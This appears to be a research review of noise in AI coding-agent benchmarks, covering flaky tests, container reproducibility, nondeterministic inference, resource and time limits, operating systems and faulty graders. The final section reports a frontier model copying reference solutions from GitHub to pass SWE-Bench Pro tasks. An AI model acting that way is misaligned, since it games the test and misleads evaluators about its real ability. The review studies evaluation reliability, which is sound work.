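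Other work made the variation easier to predict or remove. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that networks from repeated runs make roughly independent errors, so for tests with two possible answers, researchers can predict the variance without repeating the training. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes independent training runs that produced the same model, down to the last bit. Its method removes variation caused by starting weights, data order and GPU operations, but not by the choice of data.

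Most of this variation doesn't carry over to agent tests, because the evaluator receives a model whose weights no longer change. The codebase differences are more relevant, because a harness, like a codebase for TRPO, contains many small decisions that a published description can leave out.

### Tests that fail on small machines

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In coding benchmarks, flaky tests affect both the grader, which runs a project's tests at the end, and the agents, which often run them while they work.

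Silva, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests*, measured how often flakiness depends on the machine. They ran the tests of 52 open-source projects 300 times in each of 16 configurations. The largest had four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. The others cut the processor to a tenth of a core or the memory to half a gigabyte, slowed the disk or network, or combined these limits.

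Silva and colleagues found 608 flaky tests, of which 283 (46.5%) failed at a significantly different rate when resources were scarce. Only 86 tests were flaky on the unrestricted machine, partly because it had far fewer runs than the restricted configurations combined. They chose most of the projects because earlier studies had examined them for flaky tests, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in ordinary software.

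Lack of processor time was the most frequent trigger in the Java and JavaScript projects. In the Python projects it was lack of memory, but 52 of the 54 tests affected only by the memory limit belonged to a single project, setuptools. Problems were more likely with less than one core and less than one gigabyte of memory. Above a certain amount, extra resources made no significant difference.

One Java test checks a tool that runs JavaScript code under time and memory limits. It failed in 2 of 300 runs on the unrestricted machine, in 18 with half a gigabyte of memory, and in 80 with a tenth of a core. A grader that relied on this test would reject more than a quarter of correct solutions when run with a tenth of a core. The same problem applies to agents, because coding benchmarks use the same kind of tests.

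### Recipes, images and packages

Whether a project's software environment can be recreated later depends partly on which file was saved. A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for building a container image, and the same Dockerfile can build a different environment a month later or fail to build at all. For example, a short Dockerfile might start from an existing image labelled "python:3.13-slim" and then install the packages named in a text file. The publisher can attach the same label to a newer image, and if the text file doesn't specify exact versions, the installer normally picks the latest ones the file allows.

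The finished image is a fixed snapshot of the files. Its digest is a long number calculated from its contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the digest. A tester who requests an image by its digest gets exactly the original files, or an error if nobody has kept a copy.

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) retried 5,298 Docker image builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023. Less than two years later, only 72% still worked. The researchers could compare installed packages with the originals in 1,096 of the rebuilt images. In half of these images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version, and only 70 of the 1,096 had exactly the same versions as before.

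Writing the Dockerfile carefully helps somewhat. Of 121 Dockerfiles for Docker's official images, which experts maintain, 88% still built. But following the usual advice, such as specifying exact package versions, explained only a small part of the differences between projects. Saved images can also disappear because people delete them. Of 3,620 original images whose online location the researchers knew, 2,079 were no longer available.

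Measured reproducibility is much lower under stricter definitions. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, tried to build images from 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained a Dockerfile. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those gave an identical image when rebuilt with ordinary settings. Adjusting the build system raised that share to about 21%. Most agent tests don't need bit-for-bit identity, though, because leftover log files or a different timestamp will rarely affect a task, while a new package version is much more likely to.

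The package manager Nix builds each package from a recipe that lists everything the build needs, and it calculates an identifier from all these inputs. If any input changes, the identifier changes too, so old and new versions can be installed side by side. During the build, Nix blocks access to anything the recipe doesn't list, whereas a Dockerfile's instructions can download whatever is current.

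The same three researchers tested Nix in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2025). They repeated 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of Nix's package collection, dating from 2017 to 2023. In every snapshot, more than 99% of the packages still built. Between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical to the originals in all but one snapshot, from 2020. That snapshot's share was lower because a change in Python's package installer briefly left only 6% of Python packages identical.

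These results are much better than Docker's, but the researchers took the source code and build tools from Nix's own archive, so the test didn't cover the risk that the original files had disappeared from the internet. Nix also doesn't guarantee identical results, since some programs record the date or details of the machine during the build. *Nix* (2026) suggests calling Nix builds "repeatable" instead of "reproducible". Nix can produce container images, so benchmark developers could publish an image with a fixed digest for everyday use and a Nix recipe for rebuilding the environment later.

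Neither method fixes what lies outside the files, such as the machine's processor and memory or the outside services that a task contacts.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

The model usually runs on a separate server, which a fixed image doesn't control. As the repeated agent runs described earlier showed, its answers can vary even at temperature 0, because of rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why the rounding changes from one request to the next.

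Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, if a computer rounds every result to three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

A language model performs many additions for every token, and the server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. Each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself when the batch is large. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces. Because the batch size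 depends on how many other people are using the server, a user can get a different answer to the same prompt when the server is busier.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the unpredictable order in which GPU threads finish normally doesn't affect the text a finished model generates, although many engineers had blamed it for varying outputs. If the server receives exactly the same batch again, it calculates the same numbers. Thread order did affect the training runs that Pham and colleagues studied.

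To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then replaced the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 seconds with the first version and 42 with an improved one.

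*LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the method. In the paper's tests, however, a single request for repeatable output forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut tokens per second by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown may be why people used repeatable serving mainly for debugging and verification.

The slowdown from making output repeatable shrank sharply during 2026. *CoRun* (2026) keeps many of the fast kernels and adds padding so that they always receive a batch of the same shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and slows vLLM by only 5.4% to 6.9%, while vLLM's own repeatable mode more than doubles the time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that the software uses to choose its kernels. It takes 4% to 17% longer per token than normal serving,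 whereas existing repeatable modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal serving.

Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to accept this source of variation, but only the server's operator can remove it, so an evaluator who rents access to a model depends on the provider. Results that are repeatable on one server may also differ from those on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the type and number of GPUs can change a model's answers, especially for reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought and result.

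Repeatability also doesn't make a single run more representative. If an agent would solve a task in 60% of ordinary trials, it will either pass every time or fail every time in a fully repeatable setup. Repeatability helps engineers find the cause of a failure, but estimating the agent's chance of success requires trials that vary.

### Agents react to what they see

FreeSurfer follows the same procedure for measuring the brain whether or not its results look plausible. A one-bit difference can change how many times a loop runs, but it doesn't make the program switch to another method. An agent reads each command's output before choosing the next command, so a fault in the environment can change its strategy as well as its result. For example, if a package is missing, one model may install it, while another may write its own replacement and introduce a bug.

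Even harmless differences between trials can affect an agent's decisions. Test software often prints how many seconds the tests took, and the harness passes this text to the model. Two trials with the same image and a perfectly repeatable model server can therefore give the model different input after the first test run, and the agent may act differently from then on.

The Java test from Silva and colleagues' study illustrates how the effect of a fault can depend on the agent. The test fails in 2 of 300 runs on the unrestricted machine and in 80 of 300 with a tenth of a core. Suppose two agents have each written a correct fix and use this test to check it. On the slower machine, an agent that trusts a single result would start changing correct code 27% of the time. An agent that repeats a failed test before acting would do so only 7% of the time, if the failures are independent. The gap between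 the agents is about 20 points on the slower machine but less than one point on the faster one, so an evaluator with only the faster machine would hardly see that the second agent is better at handling unreliable tests.

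## Experiments that vary memory, processor and time limits

In early 2026, Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. Anthropic ran the tasks on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, software that starts containers on many machines and enforces their resource limits. Up to 6% of the tasks failed because of errors in this system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Gian Segato's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, which Anthropic published that February, explains the cause and describes the experiment that followed.

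Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes with recommended processor and memory allocations. Anthropic's cluster enforced these allocations exactly. The leaderboard ran the same task files on another provider's system, which let containers briefly exceed their allocations without killing them.

### Why a brief memory spike can end a trial

Container systems use two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the host reserves for a container in advance, and the kill threshold is the amount at which the system terminates it. If an evaluator sets both to the same value, the container has no margin above its allocation, so a memory spike of a second or two ends the trial. A container that reaches its processor limit, however, only runs more slowly.

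Coding agents' memory use often spikes. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code without resource limits on 111 software tasks, using one model for all of them and a second model for 33 of them. The agent program needed about 185 MB. Memory use rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB when the agent ran tests or installed packages, then fell again. In the most extreme trial, it averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB.

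If the task file for that trial had specified 4,000 MB, a cluster that killed containers at exactly that amount would have ended the trial, even though the agent used less than 7% of its allowance on average. With a kill threshold of 12,000 MB, the agent would have finished, and the host would still have needed to reserve only 4,000 MB.

A published limit may also have had no effect. *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents manage changing workloads, recorded a memory limit of 8 GiB for each container, but the system let containers use more. Anyone who set the same limit on a cluster that enforces it would be running a harder test.

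### Anthropic's six settings

Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The strictest setting, 1x, guaranteed each task the resources in its specification and killed it if it exceeded them, while the loosest had no cap.

| | 1x (strict) | 3x | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials lost to infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
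| Pass rate compared with 1x | – | No detectable change (*p* = 0.40) | About 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, errors fell by 3.7 points, but pass rates differed by just under 2 points. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 40% of the time. Anthropic examined the trials and found that most of the agents whose containers crashed at 1x had not been on track to reach a correct solution, so preventing the crashes mostly meant that they failed in another way.

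Above 3x, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial saved from a crash had passed, that would leave more than 2 points of the gain unexplained. Anthropic's explanation is that the extra resources made new approaches workable, such as installing large packages, starting resource-intensive subprocesses or running memory-intensive test suites.

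That explanation is plausible, but the turning point at 3x is less certain than the overall gain. Anthropic gives a *p*-value below 0.01 for the full step from 1x to uncapped, but none for the smaller step from 3x to uncapped. The specifications also cover both processor and memory, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. The killed containers suggest that memory mattered more.

Evaluators differ in how they count killed trials, which also affects the score. Suppose an agent passes 60% of all trials at 1x and loses 5.8% to infrastructure errors. Dropping the lost trials would raise its score to 63.7%, which is too high if most of them would have failed anyway. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, excludes trials interrupted by outside failures but scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. That rule fits Anthropic's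 findings well, because an agent's choice of method partly determines how much memory it needs.

### One task, two strategies

The Terminal-Bench task bn-fit-modify asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables influence one another's probabilities. Some models first install the usual Python data science packages, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent writes any of its solution. Other models code the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

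A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose either strategy works 90% of the time with enough memory, but the packages never fit under the tight limit. Model A installs them in 80% of its trials and model B in 20%. Both models pass 90% of trials with enough memory, but under the tight limit A passes 18% and B passes 72%. A could have switched strategies after a failed installation, but killing the container ends the trial.

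A tight limit favors agents that use few resources, and a loose one favors agents that make good use of the resources available, so neither gives the "true" ranking.

### How far the result extends

Anthropic repeated the experiment with several Claude models. More resources helped each of them, but by different amounts, as one would expect if the models tend to use different strategies. Other companies' models seemed to follow the same pattern, but Anthropic hadn't tested them rigorously.

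Anthropic also ran the experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten trials each. Scores rose steadily as memory increased, and at five times the baseline they were 1.54 points higher. A smaller effect than on the first benchmark makes sense, because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. Anthropic gives no *p*-value. If the model solved about three-quarters of the problems, and difficulty followed the distribution that Wang found typical, variation between trials would give this difference a standard error of about 0.9 points. The gain would then be about 1.7 standard errors, which is weak evidence by itself, though the steady rise across several memory settings makes chance a less likely explanation.

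The closest thing to an independent replication is *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, by Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services. They ran 13 proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 2 in their own harness, five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without. All 13 scored higher without the limits, by an average of 5.6 points. The table shows six of the models.

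| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

Opus 4.6 overtakes GPT-5.3 for first place, but the gap between them is well within the margin of error both times. The change is clearer for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 9.4 points to 1.4.

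Across the 13 models, the gains have a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With Wang's distribution, chance variation between trials would alone produce a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so the limits probably held some models back more than others. Five runs are too few to measure how much more or less they affected any particular model.

Gupta and colleagues traced most of the improvement to a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits, and named five of them. An agent that went from always failing five of the 89 tasks to always solving them would score 5.6 points higher, which equals the average gain. Because so few tasks account for most of the gain, its size depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark includes. The experiment removed the memory and time limits together, so it supports Anthropic's general finding but doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing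 the memory limit.

### Time limits, slow servers and busy machines

A time limit covers everything that happens during a trial, including waiting for the model's server and downloading packages. Suppose an agent has five minutes to make 40 calls to the model and run commands that take 80 seconds in total. If each call takes five seconds, the agent finishes in 280 seconds. If each call takes six, it needs 320 seconds and runs out of time, even though the model's responses are the same.

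Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested the effect of time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard limits, more than half of the failed trials had run out of time. The researchers gave some of the agents up to 32 times as long. GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2 under the standard limits, and the extra time closed most of that gap. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5, so most of the advantage of Codex over Terminus 2 came from its speed.

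More time didn't help with everything. Few agents still ran out of time at the longest limit, and agents built on smaller open-weight models levelled off at a lower share of tasks solved. The breakdown of failures excludes trials that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the raw total. If those errors were concentrated in certain tasks or agents, timeouts could make up a different share of all failures.

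Testing longer time limits requires new trials, but an evaluator can estimate the effect of shorter ones from existing records. *AlphaDiana* (2026) does this for agents on reasoning tasks at 17 cutoffs, counting correct answers that arrived after each cutoff as failures. The method assumes that agents would have worked the same way with less time, which is reasonable if they don't know the limit but doubtful if the prompt mentions it. In the *AlphaDiana* records, harnesses that took longer weren't consistently more accurate.

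There is less evidence on server speed and machine load. Anthropic noticed that its pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's server responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but the company hasn't quantified this anecdotal observation. Gupta and colleagues saw in their logs that slow responses and retries used up the agents' time. Running several tasks on one machine also divided its network bandwidth, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. They suggest that each of these factors can move scores by 5 to 10 points, but their published comparison covers only the memory and time limits.

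Justin Bauer, a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, ran reference solutions and graders in parallel and back to back, and found failures that a single clean run would have missed. Because the reference solution is the same every time, these runs are an easy way to detect problems caused by load before testing any model.

Longer time limits don't necessarily bring models closer together. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model both under the standard conditions and with four-hour limits plus the task repairs of version 2.1. According to the summary page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Mythos Preview rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4 from 68.3% to 75.3%, widening the gap from 13.7 to 16.8 points. Because the limits and the tasks changed together, the effect of the extra time can't be separated from that of the repairs.

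Changing a limit can also break a leaderboard's rules by accident. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted what would have been the top score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, after giving its agent 30 minutes for every task when most tasks allowed five. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the team withdrew the score for this reason, and that the agent took first place again when OpenBlock Labs reran it with the correct limits.

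### Should readers ignore leads under 3 points?

Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. It bases this on the spread of just under 2 points between 1x and 3x, plus confidence intervals that it puts at 1 to 2 points.

Adding the 2-point spread to a confidence interval may count chance twice, because with a *p*-value of 0.40 the spread may itself be due to chance. The interval is also too narrow for a typical Terminal-Bench result. Gupta and colleagues ran 445 trials per model on Terminal-Bench, and their 95% intervals were mostly between 4 and 5 points either way. On SWE-bench Verified, they ran 2,500 trials per model, and the intervals were usually 1.5 to 2 points.

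Reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues showed that a 3-point lead can be meaningless even when the setups are identical. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one trial each, 3 points is a difference of two tasks.

The threshold can also be too low because real setups differ by more than the 1x to 3x range. For its Claude Opus 4.6 results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic guaranteed each task its specified resources and set the kill threshold at three times that amount. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports testing two coding models with 32 processors and 48 GB of memory for every Terminal-Bench task, and it compares the results mostly with scores published by other developers. Anthropic's experiment found a 6-point difference between its extreme settings, and removing time limits as well can add to that.

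No single number will work for every benchmark, since memory had a much smaller effect on SWE-bench. It makes more sense to calculate the error due to chance from the number of tasks and trials, then measure the effect of resources by running the same agent at two settings.

### How Terminal-Bench set its new limits

In version 2.0, task writers set the limits according to their own use, and some reference solutions barely fitted. For version 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues raised the limits that were too tight, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed. This ensures that a known answer will run, but an agent has to find the answer first and may install packages or try several approaches, which helps explain why so many agents still ran out of time.

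For version 4.0, released in August 2026, the Terminal-Bench team instead based the limits on what agents needed. Following Anthropic's method, Segato ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, and the team then looked for reasonable limits that didn't affect the final scores. The team raised the processor and memory limits and gave every task eight hours. Agents ran out of time less often than in version 3.0, and most of the remaining errors were model refusals or replies that exceeded the output cap.

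Limits that suit most models can lower the score of an unusual one. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time occasionally, so its score may partly reflect slowness.

Anthropic recommends publishing both a guaranteed allocation and a kill threshold for each task, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a threshold of three times the allocation. Small experiments are noisy, however, so with few enough trials almost any pair of limits would pass this test. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, say 1 point, and require enough trials to rule out anything larger.

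Generous limits also make the benchmark less informative about efficiency, because an agent that needs seven hours and a large machine gets the same credit as one that finishes in ten minutes on a small one. Terminal-Bench Challenges, a separate set of projects that Terminal-Bench (2026) released in June, has no time or resource limits. Its tasks take days and cost more than $1,000 each, so the evaluator's budget may determine how many trials an agent gets.

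## Tests across operating systems, dependency versions and graders

An evaluator can change a memory or time limit by editing one number. Changing the operating system is harder, because the commands, the harness and often the tasks must change too. Software packages and outside services change without the evaluator's involvement, and a faulty grader can reject correct work on any machine.

### Linux and Windows

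Most coding benchmarks run only on Linux. In *OS-BENCH*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on both Linux and Windows. They took 111 open-source projects that support both systems, removed the code that supports one system, and asked agents to restore it. Of the 140 tasks, 91 lack Linux code and 49 lack Windows code. A patch has to pass the tests on the system it repairs without breaking the project on the other.

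The best Linux score was 26.4%, from Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenHands. The best Windows score, from GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.0 points lower. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 23.1% in its best Linux harness and zero on Windows.

The harness changed along with the operating system. Jin and colleagues used three harnesses on Linux: OpenHands, Claude Code and a research harness called SWE-agent. None runs in Windows containers, so they ran every model on Windows with a fourth harness, Win-agent. Its tools match those of SWE-agent, so the fairest comparison of the operating systems is between results from these two harnesses.

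| Model | Best Linux harness | SWE-agent on Linux | Win-agent on Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.2 | 18.7 | 20.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.9 | 20.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.6 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.4 | 25.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.1 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.9 | 20.9 | 4.1 |

With matching tools, GPT-5.6 Sol does slightly better on Windows than on Linux, and Sonnet 5 falls by 11 points instead of 23. The other four models still do worse on Windows.

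Chance could explain some of these results. The 6-point gap between the best scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by two tasks on Linux and trails it by two on Windows, so the change of leader is weak evidence. Chance is less likely to explain Sonnet 5's zero. A model that solves 11% of tasks would fail all 49 only about once in 300 attempts. Jin and colleagues also gave Sonnet 5 two runs and counted a task as solved if either run solved it.

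The tasks also differ, since one set involves restoring Linux code and the other Windows code. The two sets contain different mixes of programming languages, but this has little effect on the leading score. If Opus 4.8 kept its Linux success rate in each language and faced the Windows mix, it would score 25.5% instead of 26.4%. Differences in the size and difficulty of the missing code are harder to adjust for.

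The scoring rule has a much larger effect. If a patch only had to pass on the system it repairs, the best scores would be 54.9% on Linux and 26.5% on Windows, a gap of 28 points instead of 6. Much of the Linux lead disappears when the patches must also keep the Windows version working. In Claude Code, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 patches that passed on Linux, but only 22 also passed the Windows check.

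In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two systems using tasks from real problem reports. They used the RepoLaunch agent, which sets up software projects so that their tests can run, to add Windows tasks and more programming languages to SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark that is regularly updated with recent problems.

GPT-5.5 scored between 37.2% and 40.0% in three Linux harnesses, but 26.7% on Windows. Li and colleagues write that every model did worse on Windows, but their tables show Claude 4.5 Sonnet rising from about 28% to 30.0% and ranking first there. The Windows set has only 65 tasks, so Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 is about two tasks.

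This comparison has the same problems as OS-Bench, because the Windows tasks come from separate, Windows-specific problem reports and the agents again used Win-agent. The Linux machines were also more powerful, with 96 processor cores and 1 TB of memory each, compared with 16 cores and 16 GB for the Windows machines.

On Windows, agents more often failed to run the project or reproduce the reported problem, but they less often wrote a faulty fix. This was apparently because many fixes were simple, such as converting a file path from the Linux format to the Windows one. A lower overall score could therefore come from trouble with the Windows command line, even if the programming was easier.

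A cleaner experiment would use bugs in code that works the same way on both systems, and give agents the same harness and machines of the same size. The 111 projects in OS-Bench could supply such tasks, since they all build and run on both systems. Neither benchmark compares processor families, such as the x86 chips in most servers and the ARM chips in recent Macs. That comparison would need the same design, with native builds for both families instead of emulation.

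### The same solution on a different host

Running reference solutions can reveal differences between hosts as well as problems caused by load. Shi and colleagues ran the reference solutions for FeatureBench, a set of 200 tasks that involve adding features to Python projects. All 200 passed in Docker, and 198 passed on the cloud provider Modal. Both failures were temporary, one caused by a download that timed out and the other by a crash in SciPy, a scientific computing library.

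Other differences between hosts are permanent. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* from the AI company Poolside describes one. A test for Tokio, a Rust library for network programs, expects an error when one side of a connection disappears while the other is still connecting. The kernel in Poolside's isolated test machines didn't send the signal that produces this error, so the test failed every time, even on code no agent had touched. No container image could have prevented this, because containers use the host's kernel. Poolside changed the test to pass with or without the error.

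A fault like this becomes a confounder when each developer tests its own model on its own machines.

### Dependency drift

Dependency drift can break a task even if the machine stays the same. Poolside found such drift in 9 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and updated them. Suppose these nine tasks broke after one developer had tested its model but before another tested an equally good one. If both models would normally solve 60% of these nine, the second model's overall score would be about 6 percentage points lower.

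Poolside's repairs to SWE-bench Verified show that small details of a test environment can affect grading. In one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the image contained version 68.0.0 of setuptools, a tool for building Python packages. That version printed a warning about outdated code, which made the grader fail correct work. Going back to version 58.0.0 fixed this. In another task, from the documentation tool Sphinx, the tests tried to open a web page that now refuses access.

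Some outside services that tests depend on fail only when they are busy. Eight tasks from Requests, a Python library for web connections, contact a public test site that can return errors under heavy load. Poolside ran its own copy of the site alongside the tests. It also stored copies of the packages needed by seven Terminal-Bench tasks, because package sites limit how much one customer can download in a short time. Those limits may affect a laboratory that runs hundreds of trials at once but not one that runs them one at a time.

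Pinned images don't cover what an agent or grader downloads during a trial. They are also difficult to build for old versions of a project when the installer picks recent releases of packages. SWE-bench-Live addresses the build problem for Python tasks with a "time machine", which lets the setup agent install only package releases from before the date of the project version. This keeps later, incompatible releases out of the image, but it doesn't control the websites that the tests contact.

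Recreating old environments remains unreliable. Li and colleagues used RepoLaunch to try this for 152 tasks from three existing benchmarks, choosing tasks from each project that were as far apart in time as possible. With Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch built 138 of the projects. For 127 tasks, or 84%, it also recovered at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed after it. With GPT-5, it recovered such a test for only 98 tasks.

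### Reference solutions that fail their own tests

Running the reference solution is the standard way to check that a task works. The Harbor adapters team did this for each benchmark that comes with solutions, and Shi and colleagues report that the solutions scored below 100% on several of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference solutions that passed | Reported causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
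| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 99.2% | Errors in the data or infrastructure |
| SWT-Bench | 433 | 97.7% | Misread test output from one project |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 97% | 15 invalid solutions and 9 timeouts |
| GSO | 102 | 87.3% | Variation in running times |

GSO fails most often because it asks agents to make programs faster, so its grader has to measure speed. Thirteen of the reference solutions didn't consistently beat the required time. The same patch could pass on a machine with little else running and fail on a busy one. The other benchmarks' graders mostly check whether a program gives the right result, which depends less on the machine.

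Broken tasks make up a larger share of an agent's failures as the agent improves. If 3% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible to pass, they account for about 6% of failures for an agent that solves half of the working tasks, but about 61% for an agent that solves 98% of them. When Shi and colleagues selected hard tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four of the rejected tasks, the grader waited for simulated events that never occurred, so every trial ran out of time whatever the agent did.

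A grader that accepts the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions. In SWE-Bench Pro, 97% of the reference solutions pass, yet OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a program in a single file, and its instructions allowed the agent to compile the program in the same folder. The grader failed any agent that did this, because it required the folder to contain only the program's source file. A reference solution that left no compiled file there would pass this check.

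### What repairs did to the scores

When Buchanan and colleagues prepared Terminal-Bench 2.1, they found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. After the repairs, agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. The correlation between the old and new ranks was 0.958, where 1 means an identical order. This suggests that most of the defects held the agents back by similar amounts.

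Closely ranked agents can still swap places when the correlation is that high. If three pairs of neighbours swapped places on a leaderboard of ten agents, the correlation would be 0.96. The repairs also confound comparisons between scores from version 2.0 and version 2.1, since they raised scores by up to 12 points, which is more than most of the gaps between leading agents.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks and removed another 89. AI agents flagged suspicious tasks, and 23 software engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. If an engineer corrected a task's instructions, a colleague who hadn't seen the original task or the reference solution wrote a new solution from the corrected text. The team kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

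| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the grader or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss errors or check irrelevant details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the benchmark, but the old version did not necessarily mark 66% of answers wrongly. Many repairs only made the grader run fewer unrelated tests, which would have changed a result only if one of the dropped tests had failed or the machine had run out of memory or time. Fifteen other repairs reworded instructions that had no defect.

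Some faults lowered scores and others raised them. In one task, the instructions were to use a folder's name as a fallback, so two agents reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions didn't mention. In another task, the tests covered only the error handling of a new cache, so a version that never stored anything would have passed.

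The size of the grading machine affected results. For Go projects, the grader tested the entire project instead of only the relevant packages. Dan and colleagues limited the tests to those packages in 253 tasks, which eliminated failures caused by timeouts and lack of memory. These failures happened after the agent had finished, so they are separate from the effect of memory limits on how the agent works.

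A bigger machine caused a different problem because a Python test runner chose its number of parallel workers automatically, normally one per processor core. It sometimes started 128 workers for a small test file, crashed and reported that no tests had run. Dan and colleagues capped the number of workers at four in 239 tasks. An evaluator using a machine with fewer cores might never have seen this fault.

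Missing system files had similar effects. One test needed SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware security device, but the image didn't contain it, so the test runner skipped the test and the grader counted it as a failure. Five other tasks lacked kernel header files, which programs use to communicate with the operating system.

Grading errors can also depend on which commands an agent uses. Some agents use a Git command that sets their changes aside and then restores them. In Python projects, this could leave behind compiled files that looked up to date but came from the original code, so the grader tested the old code instead of the agent's repair. Two agents could submit the same correct patch and get different results because only one had used the command.

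After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 in the same harness solved 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. A couple of remaining faults in the environment could therefore determine which model ranks first. The lowest of the 11 published scores was 87.2%, so the benchmark still separates the weaker agents from the leaders.

### Network access

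The network setting had the largest effect in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The difference of 114 tasks equals almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark.

Dan and colleagues found a similar effect when they made their own repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. When they blocked access to solutions, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. Ordinary variation between runs could produce changes in both directions, but not such a large imbalance.

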